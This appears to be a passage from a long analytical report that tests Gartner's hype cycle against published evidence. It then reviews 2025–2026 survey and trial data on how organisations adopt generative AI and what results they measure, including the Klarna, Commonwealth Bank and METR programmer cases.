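This ambiguity affects Gartner's charts too. Raskino says Gartner tracks general innovations rather than specific products, so it would follow mobile commerce but not the iPhone. Hadoop's suppliers could therefore lose their market while big data stayed on the chart.

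Gartner (2010) placed cloud computing just past the peak of inflated expectations and expected disillusionment to follow. Around 2013, however, Raskino told The Irish Times that cloud computing and big data were both at the top of the peak, so cloud computing had either returned there or never left. Raskino thought both ideas were stalling because businesses could not tell from the names what to do with them.

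Gartner's hype cycle chart at that time showed cloud computing and big data side by side, and nothing on it suggested that cloud computing would keep growing while big data's best-known product collapsed. In 2014, the year Google said it had given up MapReduce, Gartner moved big data past the peak because it judged that the market had settled on a reasonable set of approaches. A company deciding whether to sign a contract with Cloudera needed to know which approaches would last, and it could not learn that from big data's position on the chart.

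Observers disagree about whether cloud computing had a trough. Hung LeHong, another Gartner analyst, spoke of negative hype about it, according to WHYY's *Believe the hype*. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), describes its rise as "a pretty straight line", with neither euphoria nor a bust. Both descriptions could be accurate if LeHong was referring to what people said and The Economist was referring to what they bought. Whether cloud computing supports the hype cycle would then depend on which of the two a test measures.

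### Testing the curve

*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) remarks that the popularity of Gartner's curve seemed to be taken as proof that it was valid, though researchers had had little success in confirming it. The paper proposes a theory that would produce such a curve and finds that it fits, at least roughly, publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens. This example was selected from many technologies tested, so it shows that a technology can follow the curve but not how often that happens.

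Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, combined Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and followed how Gartner treated each one. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal) they also counted news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach", and recommended that Gartner base its charts on a mathematical model so that its analysts could measure a technology's position.

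In *The hype cycle model*, published six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's records for evidence that technologies went through hype cycles, and found that the reports were inconsistent with one another. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, but suggested looking for them within other models of how technologies develop. The paper uses the same 46 technologies and three test cases as Steinert's earlier one, so the two amount to one test. Power stations also take years to plan and build, so software could behave differently.

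Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist and former technology marketer, could find no review of how Gartner's old charts had held up, so he examined two decades of its yearly chart for emerging technologies and published *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, "emergent computing" disappeared from public awareness, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades longer to mature. Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany thinks people believe in the cycle partly because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest.

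The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own analysis. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It also found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. Together these estimates imply that, out of 100 technologies, roughly 50 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover, while the other 50 either spread or fade without a slump.

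These numbers are rough. The article gives no sample size and no threshold for widespread use. It quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who doubts that anyone can say much definitively about data based on "vibes". Some of the six in ten may also recover later. Speech recognition, for example, might have looked like a failure ten years after the first chart.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from 2020 work by Kaivo-Oja on 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages before gaining wide acceptance. "Most" is so far from "maybe a fifth" that the two counts must have covered different technologies or used different rules for deciding that one had passed through a stage. For example, a study that began with technologies already in wide use would miss the failures and find far more complete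 cycles. The critics have the better-documented case, but the share that follows the curve will remain uncertain until someone applies a single published rule to the whole list.

### Why a technology might recover

The Economist does describe two good examples of the full cycle. Investors in nineteenth-century Britain bought railway shares, and a crash followed. The railway companies then used the money they had raised to build lines across the country. In the 1990s investors became similarly excited about the internet, and 135 large internet companies failed after the market fell in 2000. By then telecoms firms had laid the fibre-optic cables that later carried much of the internet's traffic.

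In both cases, investors paid for something durable that other people could use after the investors had lost their money. That is a plausible reason for a recovery, so it makes sense to ask what a particular boom will leave behind. The servers in a Hadoop cluster would have been out of date within several years, which made them much less useful to later users than a railway. Hadoop left behind mostly ideas, and these mainly helped its competitors.

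The Economist lists solar power and social media among the technologies that grew without a general bust, although individual companies such as Myspace failed. It also lists home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes and Web3 (a proposed version of the internet built on cryptocurrency technology) among those that drew brief excitement and have not meaningfully recovered.

Artificial intelligence itself fits poorly on a curve with one peak. Researchers were excited about it in the 1960s, and slumps followed in the 1970s and the 1990s. After each slump, further rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment came before the steady climb that the curve would have led people to expect.

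### What the charts leave out

A technology can leave Gartner's chart for reasons other than failure. Gartner (2024) dropped "operational AI systems" from that year's AI chart after absorbing it into a broader entry called AI engineering. Technologies also change their names. Raskino says that "application service providers", which rented out software over the internet, got a bad reputation and became better known as "software as a service". A researcher could count that as one technology that recovered, or as one that failed and another that succeeded.

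Technologies can also first appear partway through the hype cycle. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. It would be hard to test whether a slope follows a trough with an entry like that.

When failures disappear from the list, the later part of the chart shows only survivors. In the example based on The Economist's estimates, 50 technologies fall into the trough and 30 never leave it. If Gartner gradually drops those 30, a later chart shows only the 20 that are recovering. Each of the 20 is in the right place, but the chart makes recovery look certain when the chance was 40 per cent.

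Gartner acknowledges that technologies can fail. In its *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst explains that a technology sometimes reaches the trough and "never comes out", and that the company regularly checks for this. Gartner labels technologies it expects to fail or be overtaken "obsolete before plateau". This is more cautious than its 2003 guide, in which Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" follow the pattern. But the chart still shows only one curve, which ends on a plateau, and technologies labelled obsolete are plotted on it with the others.

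A technology's position on the hype cycle also depends on analysts' judgement. Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, partly defended this, saying that the cycle was not specifically based on data but that the judgement of Gartner's analysts often matched that of other leading observers. Such agreement is some evidence that the analysts are right, but experts who read the same news and talk to the same companies may also make the same mistakes. Different indicators can also suggest different positions. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that media attention to generative AI went up and down while investment kept growing.

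Gartner's estimates of how long the cycle takes make the curve even harder to test. Linden and Fenn said that most technologies needed five to eight years, and Raskino later said ten to thirty. *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* said that the cycle often took three to five years, though trends may well move at a different speed from technologies. If the cycle can take thirty years, almost nothing could count as evidence against the curve, including a technology that has spent twelve years in the trough.

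### What Gartner says the chart is for

Gartner presents the hype cycle mainly as a way for clients to decide when to invest, given how much risk they are willing to take. A company that accepts that some investments will fail might invest early. A more moderate one would first want a careful comparison of costs and benefits, and a cautious one would wait until others had shown that the technology was useful. Raskino similarly told The Irish Times that the hype cycle's purpose was to compare innovations and help companies choose between them.

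A chart that accurately showed which technologies were new, overpraised or well understood would be useful to a busy manager even if technologies did not all follow the same curve and the chart could not predict anything. Clients who buy the full report, which cost $7,500 when WHYY wrote about it, also get a detailed analysis of each innovation, and the tests of the curve do not measure its quality.

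But Gartner also says its method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", and its analysts estimate how many years each one needs to reach the plateau. Those are predictions that Gartner could check. It has published such estimates for well over a thousand innovations, so it could report how many of the innovations it expected to mature within five years did so. Weather forecasters routinely publish this kind of comparison.

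### How much a trough predicts

The Economist estimates that a technology in the trough has about a 40 per cent chance of recovering. Raskino also gives a figure of about 40 per cent, but for the share of all Gartner's innovations that reach the plateau, whether or not they go through a trough. If both figures are right, learning that a technology has entered the trough should hardly change anyone's estimate of its chances.

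That match may be a coincidence, since the two counts probably define success differently. If 60 of every 100 technologies really succeeded, 40 of the 50 that avoided the trough must have succeeded, and a trough would be a bad sign. If only 30 succeeded, just 10 of those 50 did. A trough would then be a mildly good sign, perhaps because a technology has to interest many people before it can disappoint them. The available data don't show which of these is closest to the truth.

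A slump in enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence for either supporters or sceptics of a new technology. More than half of the technologies that go through one may never reach the slope of enlightenment, but a large minority have recovered. A prediction that a technology will recover in a narrower form needs separate evidence, because Gartner's curve doesn't measure the number of uses.

Gerard goes further and argues that the trough is the worst time to invoke the hype cycle, because there is no evidence then that the technology has any substance. That is true of some technologies but not all. Cloud computing had plenty of paying customers in 2010, when Gartner was predicting disillusionment. Fosdick, whose article inspired the curve, had suggested looking for such evidence, in the form of adopters who can say from experience that the technology worked for them.

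## Generative AI in organisations: adoption and measured results

Generative AI became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions and writes text on request. Researchers began measuring its use much sooner than they had with the earlier technologies. Hadoop had been spreading for years before anyone published the sizes of typical jobs, but the US Census Bureau was asking businesses about AI by September 2023. Survey results vary widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things.

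### Estimates from 25 to nearly 90 per cent

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey period ending on 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent said yes, up from 17.3 per cent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. British businesses reported somewhat more use. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes telephone interviews with 3,503 of them, and Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year to 32 per cent.

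Other surveys give much higher numbers. Flexera found in March 2026 that 81 per cent of the cloud users it surveyed were using generative AI, up from 47 per cent in 2024. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. In McKinsey's annual survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of these measures and adds one from Ramp, which handles other businesses' spending and can see what they buy.

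| Source | Share | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, October–November 2026 | 25% | US businesses with employees that used AI in the past two weeks |
| UK government, January–April 2026 | 32% | UK businesses that use AI |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Ramp's US customers that paid for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms whose executives answered, in the US, UK, Germany and Australia |
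| Flexera, March 2026 | 81% | Organisations of people who buy or use cloud services |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries |

Company size explains part of the difference. The Census Bureau counts a café with four employees and a bank with 40,000 as one business each. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with five workers each and one firm with 500. If 20 of the small firms and the large one use AI, 21 per cent of firms use it, but those firms employ 60 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but provide 56 per cent of the jobs. These firms also have the highest AI adoption rate, averaging 40.7 per cent over the six surveys to early October 2026.

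In the Census Bureau's data for the winter of 2025–26, weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also weighted by employees, found 78 per cent at about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 per cent. Allen suggests other causes. Executives may know more about what their firms do, or feel some pressure to say that they use AI, and people answering the Census Bureau may leave out trivial uses.

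Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. Flexera's respondents all work with cloud computing, so its survey leaves out businesses that don't use the cloud. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers, who are probably not typical. Ramp's data can also miss firms whose staff use only free tools. The Census Bureau's figure is the best available estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI.

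### Changing the question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that when the Bureau changed the question to cover use in any business function, the share answering yes jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

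The old series also prompted claims that companies were giving up on AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data in which use by the largest companies appeared to slip from about 14 to 12 per cent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. Under the broader question, use by those companies rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October. The two series cannot be joined, but there is no sign that the summer dip was the start of a longer decline.

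The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share answering yes barely changed. The share who did not know was 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), up from 10 or 11 per cent at the end of 2025. The new name may have confused people, but nobody has established this.

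Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. One would expect such an overestimate near a peak of hype. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

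### Access, use and dependence

A company's AI adoption rate depends on whether it counts subscriptions, any use, daily use or reliance. Suppose a company buys a chatbot subscription for each of its 1,000 employees. In a given month, 400 people try it, 120 use it every day, and 30 have reorganised their work so much that they would be stuck without it. The company could report its adoption as 100, 40, 12 or 3 per cent.

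Allen reports that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it daily in the previous week. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Dependence is harder to measure. Flexera found that 45 per cent of respondents said their organisations used generative AI extensively, up from 36 per cent in 2025. In McKinsey's survey, 44 per cent said AI was "scaling" across the enterprise, and 40 per cent of those at large organisations were scaling AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Respondents could interpret "extensively" and "scaling" generously. A more concrete sign of dependence is that 32 per cent said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Such an organisation may need the same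 tools to maintain what it built.

Technical teams usually chose Kubernetes or NoSQL databases for their organisations, but employees often chose chatbots themselves. In a 2025 study by MIT NANDA, a research project on networks of AI agents, employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed used personal chatbots for work, but only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription (Fortune, 2025). An employee who pays for a chatbot can cancel it in a minute, whereas leaving a database can take ten months. Continued use of this kind is therefore better evidence that people find a tool useful than growth in MongoDB's revenue is, though it is not evidence that the employer gains anything.

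### The 95 per cent figure

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) became famous for its claim that, despite $30–40 billion of investment, 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Many people have repeated this as "95 per cent of AI pilots fail". The University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* credits the study to Challapally, Pease, Raskar and Chari. According to PPC Land, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

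The 95 per cent figure refers to AI systems made for a particular task, either built in-house or bought from a supplier. Sixty per cent of organisations had evaluated such a system, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into production. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75 per cent. The 95 per cent counted as failures includes the 40 per cent of organisations that never evaluated such a system. NANDA estimates that general chatbots did much better, with about 83 per cent of pilots leading to implementation.

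Success also required users or executives to say that the system had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not count, and neither would one whose effects nobody had measured. A system could therefore fail this test and still have produced some return.

Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 5 per cent. NANDA says that about 67 per cent of systems developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 per cent of those built internally. Any average of those two rates would be at least 33 per cent, so "deployment" must mean something looser in that comparison. NANDA is much more careful in the report's notes than in its summary. In the notes, it calls the figures "directionally accurate" and warns that definitions of success varied between organisations and that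 the study may have ended too soon to show long-term results.

Critics have also pointed out that NANDA stands to benefit from the report's conclusions. The report attributes the failures mainly to AI systems that cannot remember or learn from feedback, and it recommends agents with memory, including NANDA's own framework. Its warning that companies are quickly running out of time to act also resembles a sales pitch.

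The interviews are more useful than the percentages. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT, although the supplier claimed to use the same underlying model. If so, the problem was the supplier's product, since the same model worked well enough in ChatGPT. For important contracts she wanted a system that remembered her clients' preferences and her earlier corrections, which neither tool did in early 2025.

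Some companies also seem to have applied generative AI to the wrong problem. Executives who were asked to divide an imaginary $100 between departments gave at least half to sales and marketing. Yet some of the largest savings NANDA recorded were in back offices, where companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. NANDA thinks sales attracted the money because its results are easy to count.

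The report is reasonable evidence that many large organisations had trouble getting custom AI tools into regular use in early 2025, but it does not establish what share of pilots failed, at that time or since.

### Abandoned projects and Gartner's forecasts

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, surveyed about 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe in 2025. It found that 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 per cent the year before. The average organisation had dropped 46 per cent of its trials before they reached production.

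This could be a bad sign, or it could reflect good management. As with the real option described earlier, a failed trial can still be worth running if the company then stops. A company that drops half its trials after spending little on each may be doing better than GEICO, which spent ten years moving to the cloud before it changed course. The survey would be more informative if it also showed how much the abandoned projects cost and how long they ran. Still, the increase from 17 to 42 per cent suggests that many companies started projects in 2023 and 2024 without much idea of what the projects were for.

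In July 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. In June 2025 it predicted that they would cancel more than 40 per cent of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers claiming to sell agents really did. The forecasts are analysts' judgements, and they are harder to check because Gartner did not say which projects it was counting.

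Gartner moved generative AI into the trough of disillusionment on its 2025 chart, and in January 2026 it said it expected AI to stay there all year. In the same announcement, it forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow by 44 per cent in 2026, to about $2.5 trillion. Spending can grow during the trough because the chart tracks expectations, not purchases. The Census Bureau's figures also show use rising steadily over the same period.

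### Klarna brings some people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024. It said that in the first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their queries in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

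The comparison of times makes the assistant look better than it is. If a company gives software the simple questions, such as when a payment is due, and gives people the disputed charges, the software will have a faster average even if it is no faster than people at either kind of question. Klarna also had a reason to advertise its use of AI, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people to do customer service remotely, on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, although many reports presented the recruitment as the company giving up on AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about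 $60 million.

Klarna clearly needed help answering millions of routine questions, and the model was good enough for most of them, but the company lacked a satisfactory way to handle the rest. This resembles the cloud case, where companies moved some work back but kept using rented servers for the jobs that suited them. The saving is Klarna's own estimate, and any revenue lost from customers who left because of poor service would have to be subtracted from it. That loss is difficult to measure.

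### Commonwealth Bank reverses 45 job cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

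The bank reversed the decision in August. It apologised and admitted that the jobs were still needed and that its assessment had not considered everything relevant. The affected employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

Even the bank's own figure was weak evidence for 45 redundancies. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 jobs, or roughly nine a working day. If an employee normally took 40 calls a day, the reduction equalled the work of about ten people. If the total number of calls was growing, it might not have justified cutting any jobs, because it would only have made the staff less overloaded than they would otherwise have been.

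The AI system may have worked as intended. The bank's mistake was to cut jobs based on the savings it expected from the system before checking the workload, much as other companies installed clusters without measuring their data. The bank is still pursuing AI, and announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month that it reversed the cuts.

### Productive workers and unchanged profits

In McKinsey's results from mid-2026, the newest from a large survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had affected their organisation's profit at all, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 per cent said that AI accounted for at least 5 per cent of profit and that its effect was significant.

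Both results can be true. If an accountant finishes a report in six hours instead of eight, profit stays the same unless the firm uses the two hours to serve another client, cut overtime or employ fewer people. A procurement executive at a large drug company told NANDA that a tool that made the team faster might get equipment to scientists sooner, but that this benefit was too far removed from profit to convince the chief executive that the tool was worth its cost.

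Tinkoff and colleagues find that the most successful 6 per cent stand out for redesigning their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Like DORA's findings about the cloud, this suggests that complementary investment matters, but both findings are only correlations. Benaich also points out that the respondents do not know what their profits would have been without AI.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported even weaker results. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. This is not very surprising given how little they used it. Even if AI doubled their speed, so that 1.5 hours of use a week replaced three hours of work, they would save only about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. These results are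 consistent with the early stages of a productivity J-curve, but also with a technology that never pays off.

About 20 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. Suppliers often charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and an agent can use a great many tokens because it rereads its material as it works. For example, if 1,000 office workers each asked a chatbot 20 questions a day at one cent per question, their company would pay $200 a day. If 50 programmers each ran an agent that cost $40 a day, it would pay $2,000.

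This resembles the cloud's measured service and leads to similar trouble, including the increase in cloud waste that Flexera attributes to AI. But a high bill can still be worth paying. If a programmer costs an employer $600 a day, an agent costing $40 a day pays for itself by saving a little over half an hour of an eight-hour day. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could alone justify the wider investment in AI. Most of the organisations in McKinsey's survey plan to spend more.

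### Software development

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran one of the few controlled trials with experienced programmers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 people who worked on large open-source projects they knew very well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They had spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers, and checking and correcting code that was often not good enough to keep.

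The trial was small, and its participants had less to gain than most because they already knew their projects in detail. A newcomer might have learned a lot from the same tools. The participants' misjudgement of their own speed probably matters more in the long run than the 19 per cent slowdown. If experienced programmers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, the reports of higher productivity from 80 per cent of McKinsey's respondents are weak evidence of a real gain.

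METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less. METR considered both estimates unreliable, and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

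The programmers' problem in early 2025 was therefore at least partly that their AI tools weren't good enough. Within a year, some of them had gone from being slowed down by AI to avoiding work without it. Their reluctance is a sign of dependence, but after the first trial it can't be taken as proof that AI makes them faster. The models have also improved since February 2026, so these estimates are already out of date. Companies that copied applications unchanged to the cloud could not expect the provider's improvements to solve their problem in the same way, because none of them would redesign the companies' software.

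Earlier trials inside companies had more favourable results. Researchers combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which randomly gave some of 4,867 programmers access to an AI assistant that suggested code. Those with access completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained most. Completed tasks are an imperfect measure, because a programmer can split the same work into more pieces, but the sample was much larger than METR's and more typical of corporate programming.

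Faster programmers do not always make a team faster. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and its reviewers can check 12. If AI raises that to 20 changes a day, the team can release 12 and leave the rest waiting, or release some without proper checks.

DORA's surveys are consistent with this. In 2024 it found that greater use of AI was associated with slightly slower software delivery and noticeably less stable releases. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90 per cent used AI at work and more than 80 per cent felt more productive, although 30 per cent had little or no trust in AI-generated code. AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable releases.

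DORA describes AI as an amplifier that makes good organisations better and exposes the weaknesses of bad ones. It recommends working in small batches, keeping careful records of changes, and giving AI tools access to the company's own documents. These are complementary investments, several of which DORA recommended before generative AI existed. These findings, like DORA's findings on cloud, are correlations. The warning about unstable releases goes against the interest of Google, which also sells AI.

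### Customer support

The best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the study could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

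Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced improved by about twice as much. After two months in the job, they performed as well as agents without AI who had more than six months' experience. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on the company's most successful conversations, so it in effect gave beginners the best agents' methods.

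The data come from 2020 and 2021, and the model was primitive by today's standards. It was good enough because the company had many similar questions, a record of good answers, and people who could reject bad suggestions. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had far better models and still struggled when they tried to replace staff. Better models can handle more calls from start to finish, so the study does not show that replacing people is impossible. But a company that uses the software to assist its agents has much less to redesign and finds out quickly when the software is wrong.

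### Effects on employment

If AI were saving companies a lot of labour, it should eventually affect how many people they employ. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how using AI had affected their total number of employees. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

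The effects on employment could be larger than these answers suggest. A corporation that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that hires one assistant. If a business never advertised a job, its manager may also not think of that as a loss of employment.

Payroll records avoid some of these problems. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including programmers, teachers and customer service staff, to official data on pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average. By the end of 2024, chatbots had no detectable effect on their earnings or hours, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 2 per cent. Time savings were larger where employers encouraged chatbot use, which again suggests that results depend on the organisation as well as the tool.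 The study ended before agents came into wide use, so it provides little evidence about firms that now give AI whole tasks.

Employers tend to expect bigger changes from AI than they get. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. In 2026 the share predicting a reduction rose to 39 per cent. They may be right this time, because the tools are much better now, but the 2025 forecast was too high, which is a reason to wait for payroll data before cutting staff.

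## Will generative AI settle into fewer uses?

Some people who compare generative AI with the earlier technologies expect businesses to end up using it for much less than they do now. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations are adopting generative AI under the same pressures that spread the cloud, NoSQL, Hadoop and Kubernetes.
2. Many of these organisations don't need it, or lack the skills and processes to use it well.
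3. Companies corrected the earlier mismatches by confining each technology to work that suited it.
4. The uses of generative AI will therefore narrow.

The conclusion is interesting only if "narrow" means fewer uses than AI has today. The number of uses could keep growing even if AI fell short of its promoters' promises and companies dropped many of their AI projects.

### Pressure from managers and from staff

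Some of the pressure to adopt AI is familiar. In *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful*, Werdmuller (2023) compared chief executives who feared being left behind to three-year-olds playing soccer, who all run after the ball.

But AI also spread upwards from employees. OpenAI says businesses took up ChatGPT after people were already using it personally. Employees who pay for a chatbot themselves aren't doing it to impress investors, and they probably aren't copying Google.

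Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some companies automated work from the top down, while at others employees began experimenting on their own. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around AI. These companies were Anthropic's customers, so they were probably happier with AI than most. Still, the comparison with earlier fashions fits company-wide AI programmes better than it fits tools employees choose for themselves.

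### Who needs it

Many organisations lack the capability to use AI well, as Commonwealth Bank did when it cut jobs before checking its workload. It is harder to show that an organisation doesn't need AI than it was to show that it didn't need Hadoop or Kubernetes. Those tools solve problems of size, whereas a chatbot can save time even for someone with a single letter to write.

What a task needs matters more when choosing a model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale. They therefore test new models only in fields such as chip design, law and finance, where extra ability is likely to be worth paying for. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most purposes (*Fable 5.2 is the New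 Bazooka*, 2026).

A company that uses the most expensive model to answer routine emails is like one that ran Hadoop on 10 gigabytes of data. But it can correct the mistake by switching to a cheaper model and still use AI for the same tasks.

### Dropping uses and finding new ones

Of the four technologies, only Hadoop clearly lost uses over time. So the claim that companies corrected their mistakes by limiting what they used the technology for fits Hadoop well, but the other three only in part.

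The number of uses companies have for AI depends on how many new ones they find as well as how many unsuitable ones they drop. Suppose they use AI for 100 kinds of work, drop 30 per cent of them each year and find 40 new ones. After a year they have 110, and the number eventually levels off at about 133 (40 ÷ 0.3), where they drop as many as they add. If they find only 20 new ones a year, the number falls towards 67.

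The earlier cases are good evidence that companies drop unsuitable uses of a technology, but they don't help much in predicting how many new uses people will find for AI. The argument that generative AI will settle into fewer uses therefore holds only if new uses soon become scarce, which depends mostly on AI itself.

### What people use AI for

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort their users' requests into types of work and publish the totals. The share of requests that goes to the ten most common tasks can show whether use is spreading. Anthropic (2026) gives this share for its chatbot, Claude.ai, and for its API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to Claude directly. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports a similar figure for work requests to ChatGPT, averaged over 74 countries.

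| Where people used AI | Period | Share of the ten commonest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | Fell from 24% to 19% |
| Claude's API | August 2025 to February 2026 | Rose from 28% to 33% |
| ChatGPT, work requests | Early 2025 to mid-2026 | Fell from 56.0% to 51.1% |

The trends in concentration are more informative than the levels, which are not comparable because OpenAI uses 165 fairly broad categories and Anthropic uses much narrower ones. Chatbot users have been spreading their requests over more tasks, while requests from the programs that businesses connect to Claude have become more concentrated.

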